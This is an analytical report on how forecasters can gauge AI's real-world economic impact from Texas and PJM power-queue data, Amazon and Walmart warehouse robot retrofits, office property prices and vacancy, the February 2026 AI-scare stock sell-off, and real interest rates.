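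AEP Texas requires its customers to show that they have money and control of the land, and to disclose overlapping requests. The 41 gigawatts it has under contract are better evidence of real demand than requests in ERCOT's queue, although AEP says the timing depends on whether enough power is available.

PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, must make the same judgment when it forecasts demand. In January 2025 it forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30. Its forecast a year later was slightly lower for the next few years, partly because, as in Texas, stricter checks of utilities' data center requests gave it better evidence about the same projects. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a grid operator counts proposed projects before comparing its forecasts from different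 years.

Federal rules could make queues in different states easier to compare. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates power lines that cross state borders, to write standard rules for connecting customers larger than 20 megawatts to the high-voltage grid. The proposal would require deposits, proof that a project is ready and charges for withdrawing, similar to the rules for power plants. It also suggested faster studies for customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. The commission has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid is mostly separate from the rest of the country, so Texas would keep its own rules.

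### Demand that never enters the queue

The queue can also miss real demand. ERCOT says its process generally doesn't cover a site that generates all its own power and has no grid connection, though the site may still have to register with the state. Long waits give companies a reason to build such sites, and the 2026 pause strengthened it. xAI did something close to this in Memphis, where it ran dozens of gas turbines.

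Air-quality permits and satellite images reveal some on-site generation, and the queue for power plants offers a less direct clue. Between the end of April and the end of June 2026, proposed gas plants in ERCOT's queue grew from 64.7 to 77.6 gigawatts. The whole queue grew by less than 10 gigawatts, so other types of project shrank slightly. New Project Media counted 17 newly proposed gas plants in 60 days. Their developers intend to connect them to the grid, and many will probably fail, as other proposed plants do, but the shift toward gas shows that power sellers also expect customers who need power at all hours.

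The large-load queue also leaves out smaller data centers. In April ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency facilities between 25 and 75 megawatts, too small to count as large loads, that had yet to connect. Together they totaled 8.8 gigawatts, almost as much as all the large loads approved so far. The pause on energizing didn't apply to them, so some developers may build several smaller sites instead of one large one. If they do, the queue would shrink while AI capacity kept growing.

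### The stage to watch

The total size of the queue is nearly useless for forecasting demand, because most of it is in the stage with the weakest evidence that projects will connect. In an example using the April queue, the assumed connection rates are 60 percent for the 22 gigawatts that had met the requirements, 25 percent for projects under review, and 5 percent for those without a study. The 60 percent rate is based on power plant developers, who withdrew more than 40 percent of capacity even after signing an agreement.

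| Stage | Gigawatts | Assumed rate | Expected to connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already approved | 9.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Requirements met | 22 | 60% | 13.2 |
| Under review | 93.7 | 25% | 23.4 |
| No study | 321 | 5% | 16.1 |
| Total | 445.8 | | 61.8 |

The 5 percent rate for projects without a study is a guess. A rate of 15 percent would raise the total by 32 gigawatts, from about 62 to about 94. That increase is larger than the 31 gigawatts in the approved and requirements-met stages combined. If the sites drew 44 percent of their approved power, as in April, the two totals would mean 27 and 41 gigawatts of actual demand, both far below the 250 gigawatts in ERCOT's preliminary forecast.

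For the next year or so, the best evidence of real demand is the list of projects that have reached ERCOT's quarterly stability assessment. In August 2026, six loads totaling about 2 gigawatts were due for the assessment that leads to connection in early 2027, and 17 others, totaling up to 6.9 gigawatts, might qualify for the next one. These projects have passed nearly every check, but the list gives only five to eight months of warning. For a forecast several years ahead, the most useful figure is the capacity of projects that have posted security, ordered equipment and signed a customer. ERCOT did not collect documents on all of this until the audit, so the December report could provide the first such count.

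That count will still not be a conversion rate. Forecasters could calculate one if ERCOT published what happened to all the requests from a given year, including withdrawn ones, and how much power the connected sites used. The 150 base-load projects of July 2026 would be a good group to follow if ERCOT separated out the sites already running. The 17 finished loads can give an earlier answer. If they receive permission in December and grow evenly over five years, they should be drawing about 1.3 gigawatts by the end of 2027, on top of the 4 gigawatts that Texas's large loads drew in the spring of 2026. If those 17 loads draw much less, forecasters will have to discount even the projects that have passed every test.

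## Whether warehouse conversions reveal the pace of automation

Even an exact count of operating data centers would not show whether their customers have changed how they work. Warehouses are one of the few workplaces where that change alters the building. The US has thousands of large ones, mostly with open floors and simple layouts, where workers repeatedly unload goods, shelve them, pick them for orders, pack them and load them onto trucks. Companies that can't automate these tasks probably won't automate a hospital ward or a restaurant kitchen soon, so slow progress in warehouses would be evidence against rapid automation elsewhere. Fast progress would be weaker evidence for it, because most workplaces are harder to automate.

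Amazon and Walmart, the two largest private employers in the US, run many of the biggest warehouses. Local newspapers follow their projects closely, so the evidence is better than it would be for smaller companies, but it depends heavily on Amazon's and Walmart's strategies.

### What a retrofit involves

The warehouse owner starts by replacing fixed shelves with either movable ones that robots carry to workers or dense racks that robots travel through. Robots need lanes closed to people and a floor level enough for fast travel. Contractors may have to repair the concrete, add charging stations and bring in more power. They may also have to change the sprinklers, because fire spreads differently through tightly packed goods. Engineers then connect the robots to the software that tracks stock and orders, and test the whole system before it handles full volume.

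Some companies convert a warehouse while it stays open. WHYY's *Working side by side* describes an Amazon warehouse in Delaware where about two dozen robotic arms sort packages and the company is adding arms on another floor. The arms process 150 percent more packages than people do, partly because they run around the clock. If the 150 percent figure compares the arms' full day with a person's ten-hour shift, the longer hours explain nearly all of the difference, since 24 hours is 140 percent longer than ten.

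Other retrofits require closing the building. Amazon spent $129 million on an inventory hub near Homestead, Florida, which opened in September 2024. Eighteen months later it announced that it would close the hub for two years and spend another $200 million on it, according to Miami Herald's *Amazon closing its warehouse hub in Homestead for a refit* (2026). The hub will become a fulfillment center, where workers pack customers' orders. Amazon expects to reopen it in mid-to-late 2028 with more than 1,000 workers, Supply Chain Dive reports, about as many as before. It is making the same change in Port St. Lucie, Florida, also over two years and for $200 million, according to WPTV.

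Most factory owners in the early days of electrification kept buildings that still worked. Amazon could close a nearly new one because its other sites in the region can take over the work, whereas a company with only one warehouse would lose two years of business. Amazon has not explained the decision. In its statements about Homestead, it describes a new function for the building but does not mention robots.

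An owner who builds a new automated warehouse can design it around the machines and keep the old warehouses running until it is ready. Walmart plans to build one in Carnesville, Georgia, for $1.3 billion (Stroh, *Walmart to build $1.3B fulfillment center in Georgia*, 2026). It will be Walmart's sixth "next-generation" center (WSB-TV, *New Walmart fulfillment center in Georgia to create 1,000 new jobs*, 2026).

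Converting an empty building also avoids lost output. Amazon plans to buy an idle warehouse in South Fulton, near Atlanta, and fill it with robots, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Amazon seeks $16M tax break to turn Atlanta warehouse into package center* (2026).

| Site | Type of project | Floor area | Announced cost | Planned jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homestead (Amazon) | Working building, closed for two years | 1.3 million sq ft | $200 million | About 1,000 |
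| South Fulton (Amazon) | Idle building | 1.1 million sq ft | $500 million | 750 |
| Carnesville (Walmart) | New building | 1.5 million sq ft | $1.3 billion | 1,000 |

The cost per square foot is about $150 at Homestead, $450 at South Fulton and $870 at Carnesville. The totals may not be comparable, since Amazon's figure for South Fulton may include the price of the building. Even so, a forecaster who counted Homestead and South Fulton as one conversion each would treat very different amounts of equipment as equal.

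### Amazon's plan to copy Shreveport

In its April 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon reported having more than a million robots in its fulfillment centers, 14 years after it bought the robot maker Kiva. It said it was "still in the early stages" of using them.

Amazon's model for the next stage of warehouse automation is a building in Shreveport, Louisiana, that opened in October 2024. It was the first Amazon building to combine eight robot systems, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, Sequoia, can store 30 million products, and an AI-guided arm called Sparrow picks up individual items. Amazon estimated that buildings of this type would be 25 percent more productive, and said it planned to bring the same systems to existing warehouses.

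In October 2025 The New York Times reported, based on internal documents, that Amazon intended to copy the Shreveport design in about 40 buildings by the end of 2027. Amazon was employing a quarter fewer people at Shreveport than it would have needed without the robots, and expected the reduction to reach about half once it added more robots. Its robotics division aimed to automate about 75 percent of the company's operations by around 2033, according to a summary of the report in Robotics and Automation News (2025). Amazon expected to avoid about 160,000 US hires by 2027 and more than 600,000 over eight years, and to save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027.

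The savings and hiring figures are roughly consistent. If the number of avoided jobs grows steadily from zero to 160,000 over three years, it averages 80,000, which adds up to 240,000 years of work. WHYY puts average pay and benefits at $29 an hour, or about $60,000 for a full-time year, so that work would have cost about $14.5 billion. Avoided labor costs could therefore account for the whole $12.6 billion in savings and leave about $1.9 billion to pay for robots.

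Amazon replied that the documents seemed to reflect one team's view rather than its overall hiring strategy, and pointed to the 250,000 people it was hiring for the holidays. An Amazon representative told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with many more robots could have a thousand employees "or more". On this account, robots let a site handle more orders, so people have more errors to fix and more machines to maintain. Shreveport needs 30 percent more staff in maintenance, reliability and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

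These accounts don't conflict, because avoided hiring is measured against a hypothetical warehouse without robots. Suppose a site would need 2,000 people without robots, including 100 in maintenance. With robots it needs 1,500, including 130 in maintenance. The company can truthfully announce 1,500 new jobs and a 30 percent rise in skilled work, and record 500 avoided jobs in its internal documents. Payroll data would show only the new jobs.

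### Stone Mountain and what has happened since

A retrofit is a better test than a new warehouse because observers can compare the same building before and after. Amazon's warehouse at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, has used mobile robots since it opened in 2020. Before the conversion, it had more than 3,000 employees and handled about 600,000 packages a day, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

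The New York Times reported that the building had about 4,000 workers and that Amazon expected it to handle 10 percent more items after the conversion with as many as 1,200 fewer people. If Amazon cut all 1,200, the remaining 2,800 would each handle 57 percent more items than before (1.10 ÷ 0.70). At the 25 percent improvement Amazon has announced for its newest buildings, the same volume would take 3,520 people, a cut of 480. Amazon told the newspaper that the final number could change.

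Local records are a poor guide to how far the conversion has gone. *Amazon delivery drones are coming to metro Atlanta* (Wenk, 2026) reports that Gwinnett County approved building permits for Amazon at Stone Mountain in May 2026, but the permits were for a delivery drone hub. A forecaster who counted permits at Amazon warehouses as evidence of robots inside would have wrongly included them.

Amazon's program has moved unevenly elsewhere. GeekWire reported in August 2026 that the company planned to more than double its fleet of robotic arms that year. Amazon is building a robotic fulfillment center of more than 3 million square feet in North Carolina, according to Retail Dive. In Europe, it plans to expand its use of a tote-handling robot from a pilot in Barcelona to 15 sites by 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

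In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, one of Amazon's most publicized machines, which coordinates several robotic arms. Amazon had stopped using it by late February 2026, though it said it would keep the underlying technology. GeekWire found that delivery stations, where drivers collect packages, remained mostly manual. Business Insider had reported a plan to automate them fully, but Amazon called the details inaccurate.

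The two Florida conversions won't reopen until 2028, so neither can count toward 40 copies of Shreveport by the end of 2027. If Amazon still intends to meet that date, most of the copies must be new buildings or conversions that keep operating. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that hundreds of robots move goods and sort packages at Tracy, California, and that staff there now spend more of their time on monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. Amazon's continued need for people at Tracy is weak evidence against the leaked targets, which were mainly about people it would not hire.

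### Walmart and Symbotic

In 2021 Walmart agreed with the robotics company Symbotic to automate 25 of the 42 regional distribution centers that supply its US stores, and in 2022 the companies extended the agreement to all 42. They expected the work to take more than eight years.

Symbotic's machines break arriving pallets into cases, which mobile robots store in a dense structure. When a store needs goods, the robots fetch the cases and robotic arms stack them on a pallet in an order that suits the store's aisles. Symbotic can install this equipment in one part of a distribution center while the rest keeps shipping. Cases are easier for a machine to grip than the loose items in an online order, so Walmart could start the program before the latest advances in AI.

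Walmart's account of staffing resembles Amazon's. In 2023 it said it expected to maintain or increase its workforce as automation made jobs less physical. In September 2025 its chief executive said its worldwide workforce would stay at about 2.1 million for the next three years, although it planned to grow the business. A forecaster watching for layoffs would miss automation's effect on employment here too, since most of it would be jobs that Walmart never advertised.

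Symbotic, a listed company, tells investors every quarter how many systems it is installing and how many are in operation. This is probably the closest thing to a public count of warehouse conversions, though it covers one supplier, and a large distribution center can contain more than one system.

### What outsiders can measure

No official US statistic counts warehouse retrofits, and the Census Bureau's surveys of companies' spending on robotic equipment don't identify individual buildings. Forecasters use other records instead, all of which have important gaps.

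Local filings are often the earliest sign of a conversion. The South Fulton project became public through a development authority's agenda in January 2026, because Amazon wanted a $16 million tax break. The filing described the robots, the jobs and the $500 million cost. The county had assessed the property at $55.6 million. But companies file such requests only where they want public money, so a count of them would partly measure how generous local governments are.

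Layoff notices are more regular, because federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or closure, but they understate how many workers a retrofit displaces. The notice for Homestead listed 616 workers at a site that employed about 1,000, and more than 300 others had already accepted transfers. At Port St. Lucie, the notice listed 494 of about 850 workers.

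Closing a warehouse for a retrofit does not always mean it will get more robots, so a forecaster would need to know what the building became. Amazon once closed fulfillment centers in four states to retrofit them for other purposes, and all of them used Kiva robots, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon confirms it will close four fulfillment centers for retrofitting*. Thousands of workers had to move or leave.

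Power upgrades are harder to track. An automated warehouse typically needs a few megawatts, far below the 75-megawatt threshold for the Texas large-load queue, and utilities rarely publish requests that small. The upgrade may also serve chargers for electric delivery vans.

Data on robot orders are easy to obtain but leave out much of warehouse automation. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, counted about 31,300 robots ordered by North American companies in 2024. Amazon's million robots, spread over 14 years, average about 71,000 a year worldwide. Most of them are mobile, while the association mainly counts robotic arms for factories. Amazon also makes many of its own robots, so those never appear as outside orders. The International Federation of Robotics does track mobile robots, and its 2025 report counted about 103,000 transport and logistics robots sold worldwide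 in 2024, up 14 percent in a year. That figure is more useful to forecasters, but it doesn't separate robots for converted warehouses from robots for new ones.

Warehouse employment figures reflect both automation and demand for goods. US warehouses had about 1.3 million workers before the pandemic and about 1.9 million in 2022, after a surge in online shopping. They then cut jobs as the surge faded, so the decline came from a change in shopping rather than from robots.

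A company's average number of employees per facility can fall because it opens smaller buildings, even if staffing at its large ones stays the same. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2025 that Amazon had about 670 employees per facility, the lowest figure in 16 years. But Amazon has opened many small buildings, including more than 85 same-day delivery centers in the US, which lower that average.

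### How much of this depends on recent AI

Most of the robots in these buildings are based on an idea older than modern AI. Kiva's robots were carrying shelves to workers before Amazon bought the company in 2012, and conveyors and automatic sorters are even older. These systems work in a controlled space with standard containers, so they don't need to recognize unfamiliar objects.

Recent AI matters most for handling varied items and for coordinating large numbers of machines. Sparrow and Vulcan, a newer arm with a sense of touch, do work that older robots couldn't. Amazon developed Vulcan for a warehouse in Spokane, Washington, and later deployed it in Hamburg, Germany, so it is far less widespread than the mobile robots. DeepFleet, an AI model that directs robot traffic, is meant to make the robots 10 percent faster, according to Automated Warehouse. That would raise output by less than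 10 percent wherever robots already spend time waiting for people.

Wages and online shopping explain much of the rest. If South Fulton's 750 workers are a quarter fewer than the site would need without robots, Amazon saves the wages of 250 people, or about $15 million a year, a 3 percent return on $500 million. If robots halve the number of workers needed, as Amazon expected at Shreveport, the company saves the wages of 750 people and the return is 9 percent. Repairs and electricity would reduce both figures. Some of the $500 million would go on things any fulfillment center needs, so the return on the robots alone would be higher. Still, the wage savings would not justify the investment unless Amazon also wanted the extra capacity and faster delivery.

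Whether a warehouse conversion is evidence of recent AI therefore depends on which machines were installed. Robotic arms that pick loose products are much better evidence than mobile shelves. They also matter more for the future, because warehouses have needed many people to grasp varied items. Robots such as Vulcan are "critical" to limiting Amazon's future hiring, according to an internal memo obtained by Business Insider and described by Robotics and Automation News.

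### Lead time and a better test

Conversions give useful warning of changes in warehouse work. Amazon announced the Homestead closure in March 2026, more than two years before the new fulfillment center is due to open. Effects on productivity would come later, once staff had learned the system. Walmart's agreement gave more notice, since it listed all 42 buildings at the start of a program lasting most of a decade.

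Warehouse conversions give little or no warning of the wider spread of AI. *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, about 4 percent of its white-collar staff, in the same month that the Times published the company's warehouse plans. Any part AI played in those cuts required no new floors, sprinklers or permits.

Better data on individual buildings would show how much conversions reveal about automation, even within warehouses. Some of this data already exists. Large warehouses must send OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a yearly injury summary that includes the average number of employees and the hours they worked, and OSHA publishes the figures by site. Researchers could match these figures to a list of conversions, with dates and types of robots, and compare converted buildings with similar ones that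 Amazon did not convert. They would also need the number of items each building handled, which only the companies have.

Stone Mountain would make a good first case. If the internal projection is right, hours worked there should fall by about 30 percent while the building handles 10 percent more items. If the public estimate of 25 percent is closer, hours should fall by about 12 percent. Without the volume figures, a fall in hours would be weak evidence of automation, because Amazon could have sent orders elsewhere. Homestead will take longer to judge, since its first full year after the refit will be 2029.

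## What property prices can reveal about AI use

Permits and injury summaries record changes a company has already begun, but the price of a building also depends on what buyers expect, because its owner will collect rent for decades. If buyers come to think AI will let companies manage with fewer office workers, they should offer less for offices long before any tenant moves out.

### How buyers value a building

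Property investors often start from a simple formula:

*value* = *net income* ÷ (*discount rate* − *rent growth*)

The discount rate is the yearly return that buyers require, roughly the interest rate on safe government bonds plus a premium for risk. Rent growth is how fast they expect the building's income to rise each year, indefinitely. A building that earns $10 million a year, with a discount rate of 8 percent and rent growth of 2 percent, is worth $10 million ÷ (0.08 − 0.02), or about $167 million.

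If buyers stop expecting rents to grow but still require a return of 8 percent, the building is worth $10 million ÷ 0.08, or $125 million. If they still expect 2 percent growth but require a return of 10 percent, it is also worth $125 million. So the same fall in price could mean that buyers expect AI to empty offices, or only that bonds now pay more. The capitalization rate rises from 6 to 8 percent in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

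About $94 million of the $167 million comes from income after the tenth year, so worries about the distant future should affect the price today. If buyers saw an even chance that AI would permanently cut the building's income by 30 percent after ten years, they would pay about $14 million less. But a rise in the discount rate from 8 to just under 8.6 percent would have the same effect, and bond yields often move that much within a year.

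### Offices in late 2026

Property firms disagree about how empty US offices are, because they count different sets of buildings.

| Firm | Date | Vacancy | Office space under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield | Third quarter of 2026 | 19.8% | 23 million sq ft |
| CBRE | Second quarter of 2026 | 18.3% | 15.4 million sq ft |
| Marcus & Millichap | June 2026 | 15.8% | Not given |

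Office vacancy is falling, according to brokerage reports. Cushman & Wakefield's *U.S. Office Report* (2026) puts it 0.3 percentage points below its peak a year earlier. CBRE's *Top-Quality Space Leads Broadening Office Market Recovery* (2026) reports the largest quarterly fall since 2015 and the fastest rent growth in six years, at 2.6 percent. But vacancy is still well above the 12.7 percent average that Marcus & Millichap's *3Q26 Office Outlook* (2026) gives for 2015 to 2019.

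Values have recovered less. GlobeSt's *Pricing Shows Recovery Is Taking Shape Sector By Sector* (2026) cites the research firm Green Street's finding that office values rose 5 percent in the year to July 2026 but were still 34 percent below their 2022 peak. The recovery is also uneven. CoStar's *US commercial property prices slip, dragged down by offices* (2026) reports that office prices fell the most when commercial property prices dropped in May, and that a Houston tower sold for nearly $160 million less than its previous price. In Manhattan, by contrast, asking rents reached a post-pandemic milestone in November, according to Davis's *Lower Manhattan Dominated NYC’s Office Market in November* (2026).

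If AI were already sharply reducing the need for offices, vacancy should be rising, but demolitions and conversions can lower vacancy by removing empty space. In a city with 100 million square feet of offices, 20 million of them empty, demolishing or converting 2 million empty square feet would cut vacancy from 20 to 18.4 percent without one new tenant. CBRE's *U.S. Real Estate Market Outlook 2026* reports that in 2025 demolitions and conversions exceeded new offices for the first time since its records began in 1988. Tenants' net demand that year was 14 percent below its 30-year average.

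Very little new space is being built. Cushman & Wakefield counted 7.1 million square feet of completions in the first three quarters of 2026, the lowest total for those months in more than 30 years. CBRE reports that space under construction is 87 percent below its peak. AI did not start that decline, because the peak came in the second quarter of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

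AI companies are renting a lot of offices. They have accounted for 30 percent of San Francisco's office leasing since 2023, and the city's vacancy rate fell from 34.7 to 29.7 percent in a year, the biggest improvement of any major US city (The Real Deal, *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand*, 2026). They now occupy a tenth of the city's office market (CRE Daily, *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco’s Office Market*, 2026). In Northern Virginia, office availability reached a ten-year low (Cornfield, *NoVA Office Vacancy Falls Again as AI, Defense Demand Builds*, 2026).

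This demand comes from companies that make AI, which pay much of their rent with investors' money, so it is poor evidence about ordinary firms that use AI. In a national average, the boom in San Francisco could even hide a fall in demand from those firms.

### The sell-off of February 2026

Share prices react faster than building sales, and for two days in February they looked like the early warning forecasters want. On Wednesday, February 11, a week after Anthropic released tools for automating legal and financial work, shares in the real estate services firms CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle fell 12 percent and Cushman & Wakefield's fell 14 percent, according to Freund and Bonilla Ramos in *Real estate services stocks sink in latest ‘AI scare trade’*. By Thursday evening CBRE was down 20 percent and an index of office landlords had lost 4.2 percent, as Walter-Warner (2026) reports in *AI jitters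 hammer office REITs, brokerages in two-day rout*.

Joe Dickstein, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said at the time that the market was allowing for "mass office-using job losses". In April he gave a different explanation in DW's *Will AI doom office space to history?* (2026). He said investors mainly feared that AI would replace the brokers and advisers at companies like CBRE, and that the danger to office demand was secondary.

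The size of the falls favors his April explanation. Landlords own the offices that would empty, yet their shares fell far less than the brokers'. London showed a similar pattern. Mortgage Professional America's *Property stocks hit by AI fears* reports that the estate agent Savills fell 7.5 percent, while the big landlords British Land and Landsec fell about 2.5 percent. International Workplace Group, which rents out serviced offices, fits less neatly because it fell 9 percent.

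The landlords' loss implies only a small change in expectations. If a landlord has borrowed 40 percent of the value of its buildings, a 4.2 percent fall in its shares corresponds to a fall of about 2.5 percent in the value of the buildings. A 5-percentage-point increase in the chance that the buildings lose half their value would account for that. By midday on Friday the landlord index had regained nearly 4 percent, so most of the change had reversed.

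Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch called the first day's drop excessive and said the risks to jobs and office demand had not changed since the day before. CBRE later beat analysts' estimates for the third quarter, although its office leasing slowed (Schiavo, 2026, *CBRE’s Q3 Earnings Top Estimates but Leasing Lags Behind*). The episode is good evidence that investors were nervous about AI, but it provides almost no evidence of how much companies were using it.

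### Remote work and interest rates

Office values had two large reasons to fall that had nothing to do with AI. One was remote work, which Arpit Gupta, Vrinda Mittal and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh studied in *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* (2022). Using records of individual leases, they found that companies advertising more remote jobs cut their office space more after the pandemic. They estimated that the value of New York's office buildings fell 45 percent in 2020 and would remain 39 percent lower in the longer run. The estimates reflect both lower rents and the greater risk that buyers saw in offices.

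The other reason is interest rates, which affect every kind of property. Green Street's figures for other sectors give a rough idea of how large that effect is.

| Property type | Value in July 2026 compared with 2022 peak |
|---|---|
| Malls | 3% above |
| Data centers | 7% below |
| Industrial (mostly warehouses) | 8% below |
| All property | 13.4% below |
| Apartments | 19% below |
| Offices | 34% below |

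Apartments are a useful comparison because people need homes whatever AI does to offices. *Multifamily Fundamentals Improve as Apartment Values Lag* (Daniel, 2026) reports that rents are improving and fewer new apartments are opening, but that high Treasury yields are holding values down.

The valuation formula can roughly reproduce the gap between offices and all property. If the discount rate on the $167 million building rises from 8 to 9 percent, its value falls 14 percent, close to the fall for all property. If buyers also stop expecting rents to grow, its value falls 33 percent, close to the fall for offices. Other combinations would fit as well, and actual rents have changed too. But on this reading, buyers giving up on rent growth would account for roughly all of the extra fall for offices, and remote work alone could have led them to do so.

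The timing is also evidence against a large AI effect on office values so far. Green Street's figures imply that in July 2025 office values were about 37 percent below their peak. Over the following year, AI use at work spread quickly while office values rose.

Commercial property prices could easily fall again for reasons other than AI use. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and Treasury yields reached levels last seen before the 2008 financial crisis. *As 10-Year Treasury Yields Rise, Commercial Real Estate Reels* (Pascus, 2026) lists inflation, oil at $105 a barrel and record federal deficits among the pressures. By October, commercial prices overall were nearly flat and the more expensive properties were still losing value, according to *Larger Properties Lag as CRE Prices Approach a Floor* (Morphy, 2026).

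### White-collar hiring

If AI reduces the need for offices, it will probably do so by reducing the number of office workers. *Rough time for office workers* (2026), from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, reports that the main white-collar sectors, such as finance and professional services, have been losing jobs since late 2022, after growing steadily in the 2010s. These sectors account for over 40 percent of US GDP.

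Marcus & Millichap estimates that office-using jobs fell by roughly 200,000 a year between 2023 and 2025. At 150 square feet each, those 600,000 workers would have filled 90 million square feet. That is more than a third of the 243 million square feet that US tenants leased in the year to June 2026, according to CBRE. Some of those workers shared desks or worked from home, which makes the estimate too high, but it also leaves out jobs that companies would once have created and didn't.

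If AI leads companies to hire fewer people, office vacancy will be slow to show it. A company that planned to grow from 200 people to 250 but stays at 200 still fills its current offices. When its lease ends, perhaps five or ten years after signing, it rents less space than it would have. Hiring figures should therefore change well before vacancy does, which makes them the better early signal.

Marcus & Millichap found that offices kept filling up in the first seven months of 2026 even though office-using employment fell by 12,000. Total employment rose by 426,000 over the same period. The firm attributes the rise in occupancy partly to workers coming in more often. Falling vacancy therefore doesn't prove that AI is not affecting office jobs, since higher attendance can fill offices even as employment shrinks.

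The cause of the job losses is uncertain. The Burning Glass Institute cites automation, including AI, but also companies correcting their overhiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations. Employment in the main white-collar sectors began to fall just after ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the decline. AI could still have deepened or prolonged it, particularly since output in those sectors has kept growing.

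### Land and buildings with power

Data centers are worth 7 percent less than in 2022, even though companies are building them at a record pace. Higher interest rates explain some of the decline. Buyers also have little reason to pay much more for an existing data center than it would cost to build a new one. The shortage is of sites with electricity, so the boom should mainly raise the price of land that has a grid connection or a good chance of getting one.

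Those land prices could be a useful check on the power queue. Suppose land in a Texas county sells for $50,000 an acre without power and $500,000 with a secured connection. If a developer pays $140,000 an acre for a site that is still waiting, the extra $90,000 is a fifth of the $450,000 that power would add, which implies about a 20 percent chance of getting it. If the connection would take two years and the buyer requires a return of 10 percent a year, the implied chance is about 24 percent. Many such sales would give an estimate, from buyers with money at stake, of the share of queued projects that will get power, although buyers in a boom may be too optimistic.

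Political delays would also affect such an estimate. In October 2026 the developer Skybox won rezoning for a 140-acre site in Hutto, Texas, but it may not learn how much power it can have until 2028 because of the state's pause on new connections, according to CRE Daily's *Skybox Wins Hutto Rezoning, but Data Center Power Is Unclear* (2026). A drop in the price of such a site would probably reflect the wait more than any doubt about AI.

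Data center developers also buy buildings for their land and wiring. In 2023 Compass Datacenters bought the former Sears headquarters in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, to replace its offices with a data center campus. Such a purchase is recorded as an office sale, so a high price would make the office market look healthier than it is. Warehouse prices can mislead in the same way. Prologis, the largest warehouse owner, has begun developing data centers on some of its sites, so part of the 7 percent rise in industrial values over the past year could come from hopes of converting warehouses to data centers rather than from demand for space for storage or robots.

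Spending on data center construction overtook spending on ordinary offices in 2025 and was roughly twice as large by the fall of 2026. Poleg's *The Buildout That Broke Away* shows that since 2019 it has also grown much faster than spending on factories or power infrastructure, though both were strong. The comparison with factories is more informative than the one with offices, because remote work and higher interest rates had already stopped most new office projects. Data centers would eventually have overtaken offices even with modest growth.

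### Real interest rates as a forecast of AI

Some economists think the interest rate is a better forecast of transformative AI than the price of any building. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the case in a widely read forum post, and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They consider the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a standard model it is

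*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *θ* is how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time, and *δ* is the yearly chance that humanity dies out. If people expect AI to make them very rich, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract lenders. If they expect AI to kill them, they have less reason to save too. Either belief should raise real rates.

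Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

How much that rules out depends on how likely investors think transformative AI is. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *θ* is 1, there is no extinction risk and ordinary growth is 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent, and a bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs about 41 cents. If AI instead raises growth to 30 percent a year from the tenth year on, people will be about 230 times richer after 30 years than they are today. An extra dollar will then matter so little to them that the bond is worth almost nothing now. Buyers who think this has a 10 percent chance will pay 10 percent less for the bond, which barely changes its yield.

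| Chance investors give to explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |

In this example, low rates are strong evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but weak evidence that they dismiss it. A small probability of explosive growth has a limited effect on the bond's price however rich AI would make people, because a 10 percent chance can't lower the price by more than 10 percent. The same limit applies to a small probability of extinction, since a bond is worth nothing to someone who won't be alive to collect.

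Critics also question the model itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean new goods as well as more of the existing ones. If AI produced a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to pay for it, which would push rates down. Others doubt that people who fear extinction would borrow and spend, because they would still have to repay the loan if they turned out to be wrong.

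Other models predict an even larger rise in rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the wealth a household holds when AI arrives determines its share of the income from AI labor. Competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates in the model to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without that competition. If the model is right, today's rates are stronger evidence against widespread belief in imminent transformative AI than the bond example suggests.

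Profiting from a correct forecast of soaring interest rates is also hard. An investor can bet against long-term bonds, but may have to wait years for a profit that would arrive when money matters much less. Few people may make the bet, so bond prices could stay wrong.

The rise in yields during 2026 is not conclusive evidence that investors expect explosive growth. In the bond example, one extra percentage point on the real rate would imply about a 25 percent chance of explosive growth, but deficits and inflation are also pushing rates up. Technology companies' borrowing for data centers may be too, and that borrowing could raise rates whether or not AI turned out to be transformative.

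This makes building prices hard to interpret, because expectations about AI can also affect interest rates. If investors came to expect rapid growth, the discount rate would rise, but so might expected rent growth in places where land is scarce. If both rose by three percentage points, the building in the first example would still be worth $167 million. Prices could therefore stay flat even if investors expected enormous change.

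### A test that could isolate AI

Comparing offices within the same city would remove most of the effect of interest rates, since a rise in rates affects all of them. Researchers could group tenants by how much of their staff's work AI could do, based on the jobs their staff held in 2022, before AI had changed the mix of jobs. They could then compare how much space each group rents when its leases end. The amount of space is a better measure than the price of the building, which also reflects buyers' guesses about the future.

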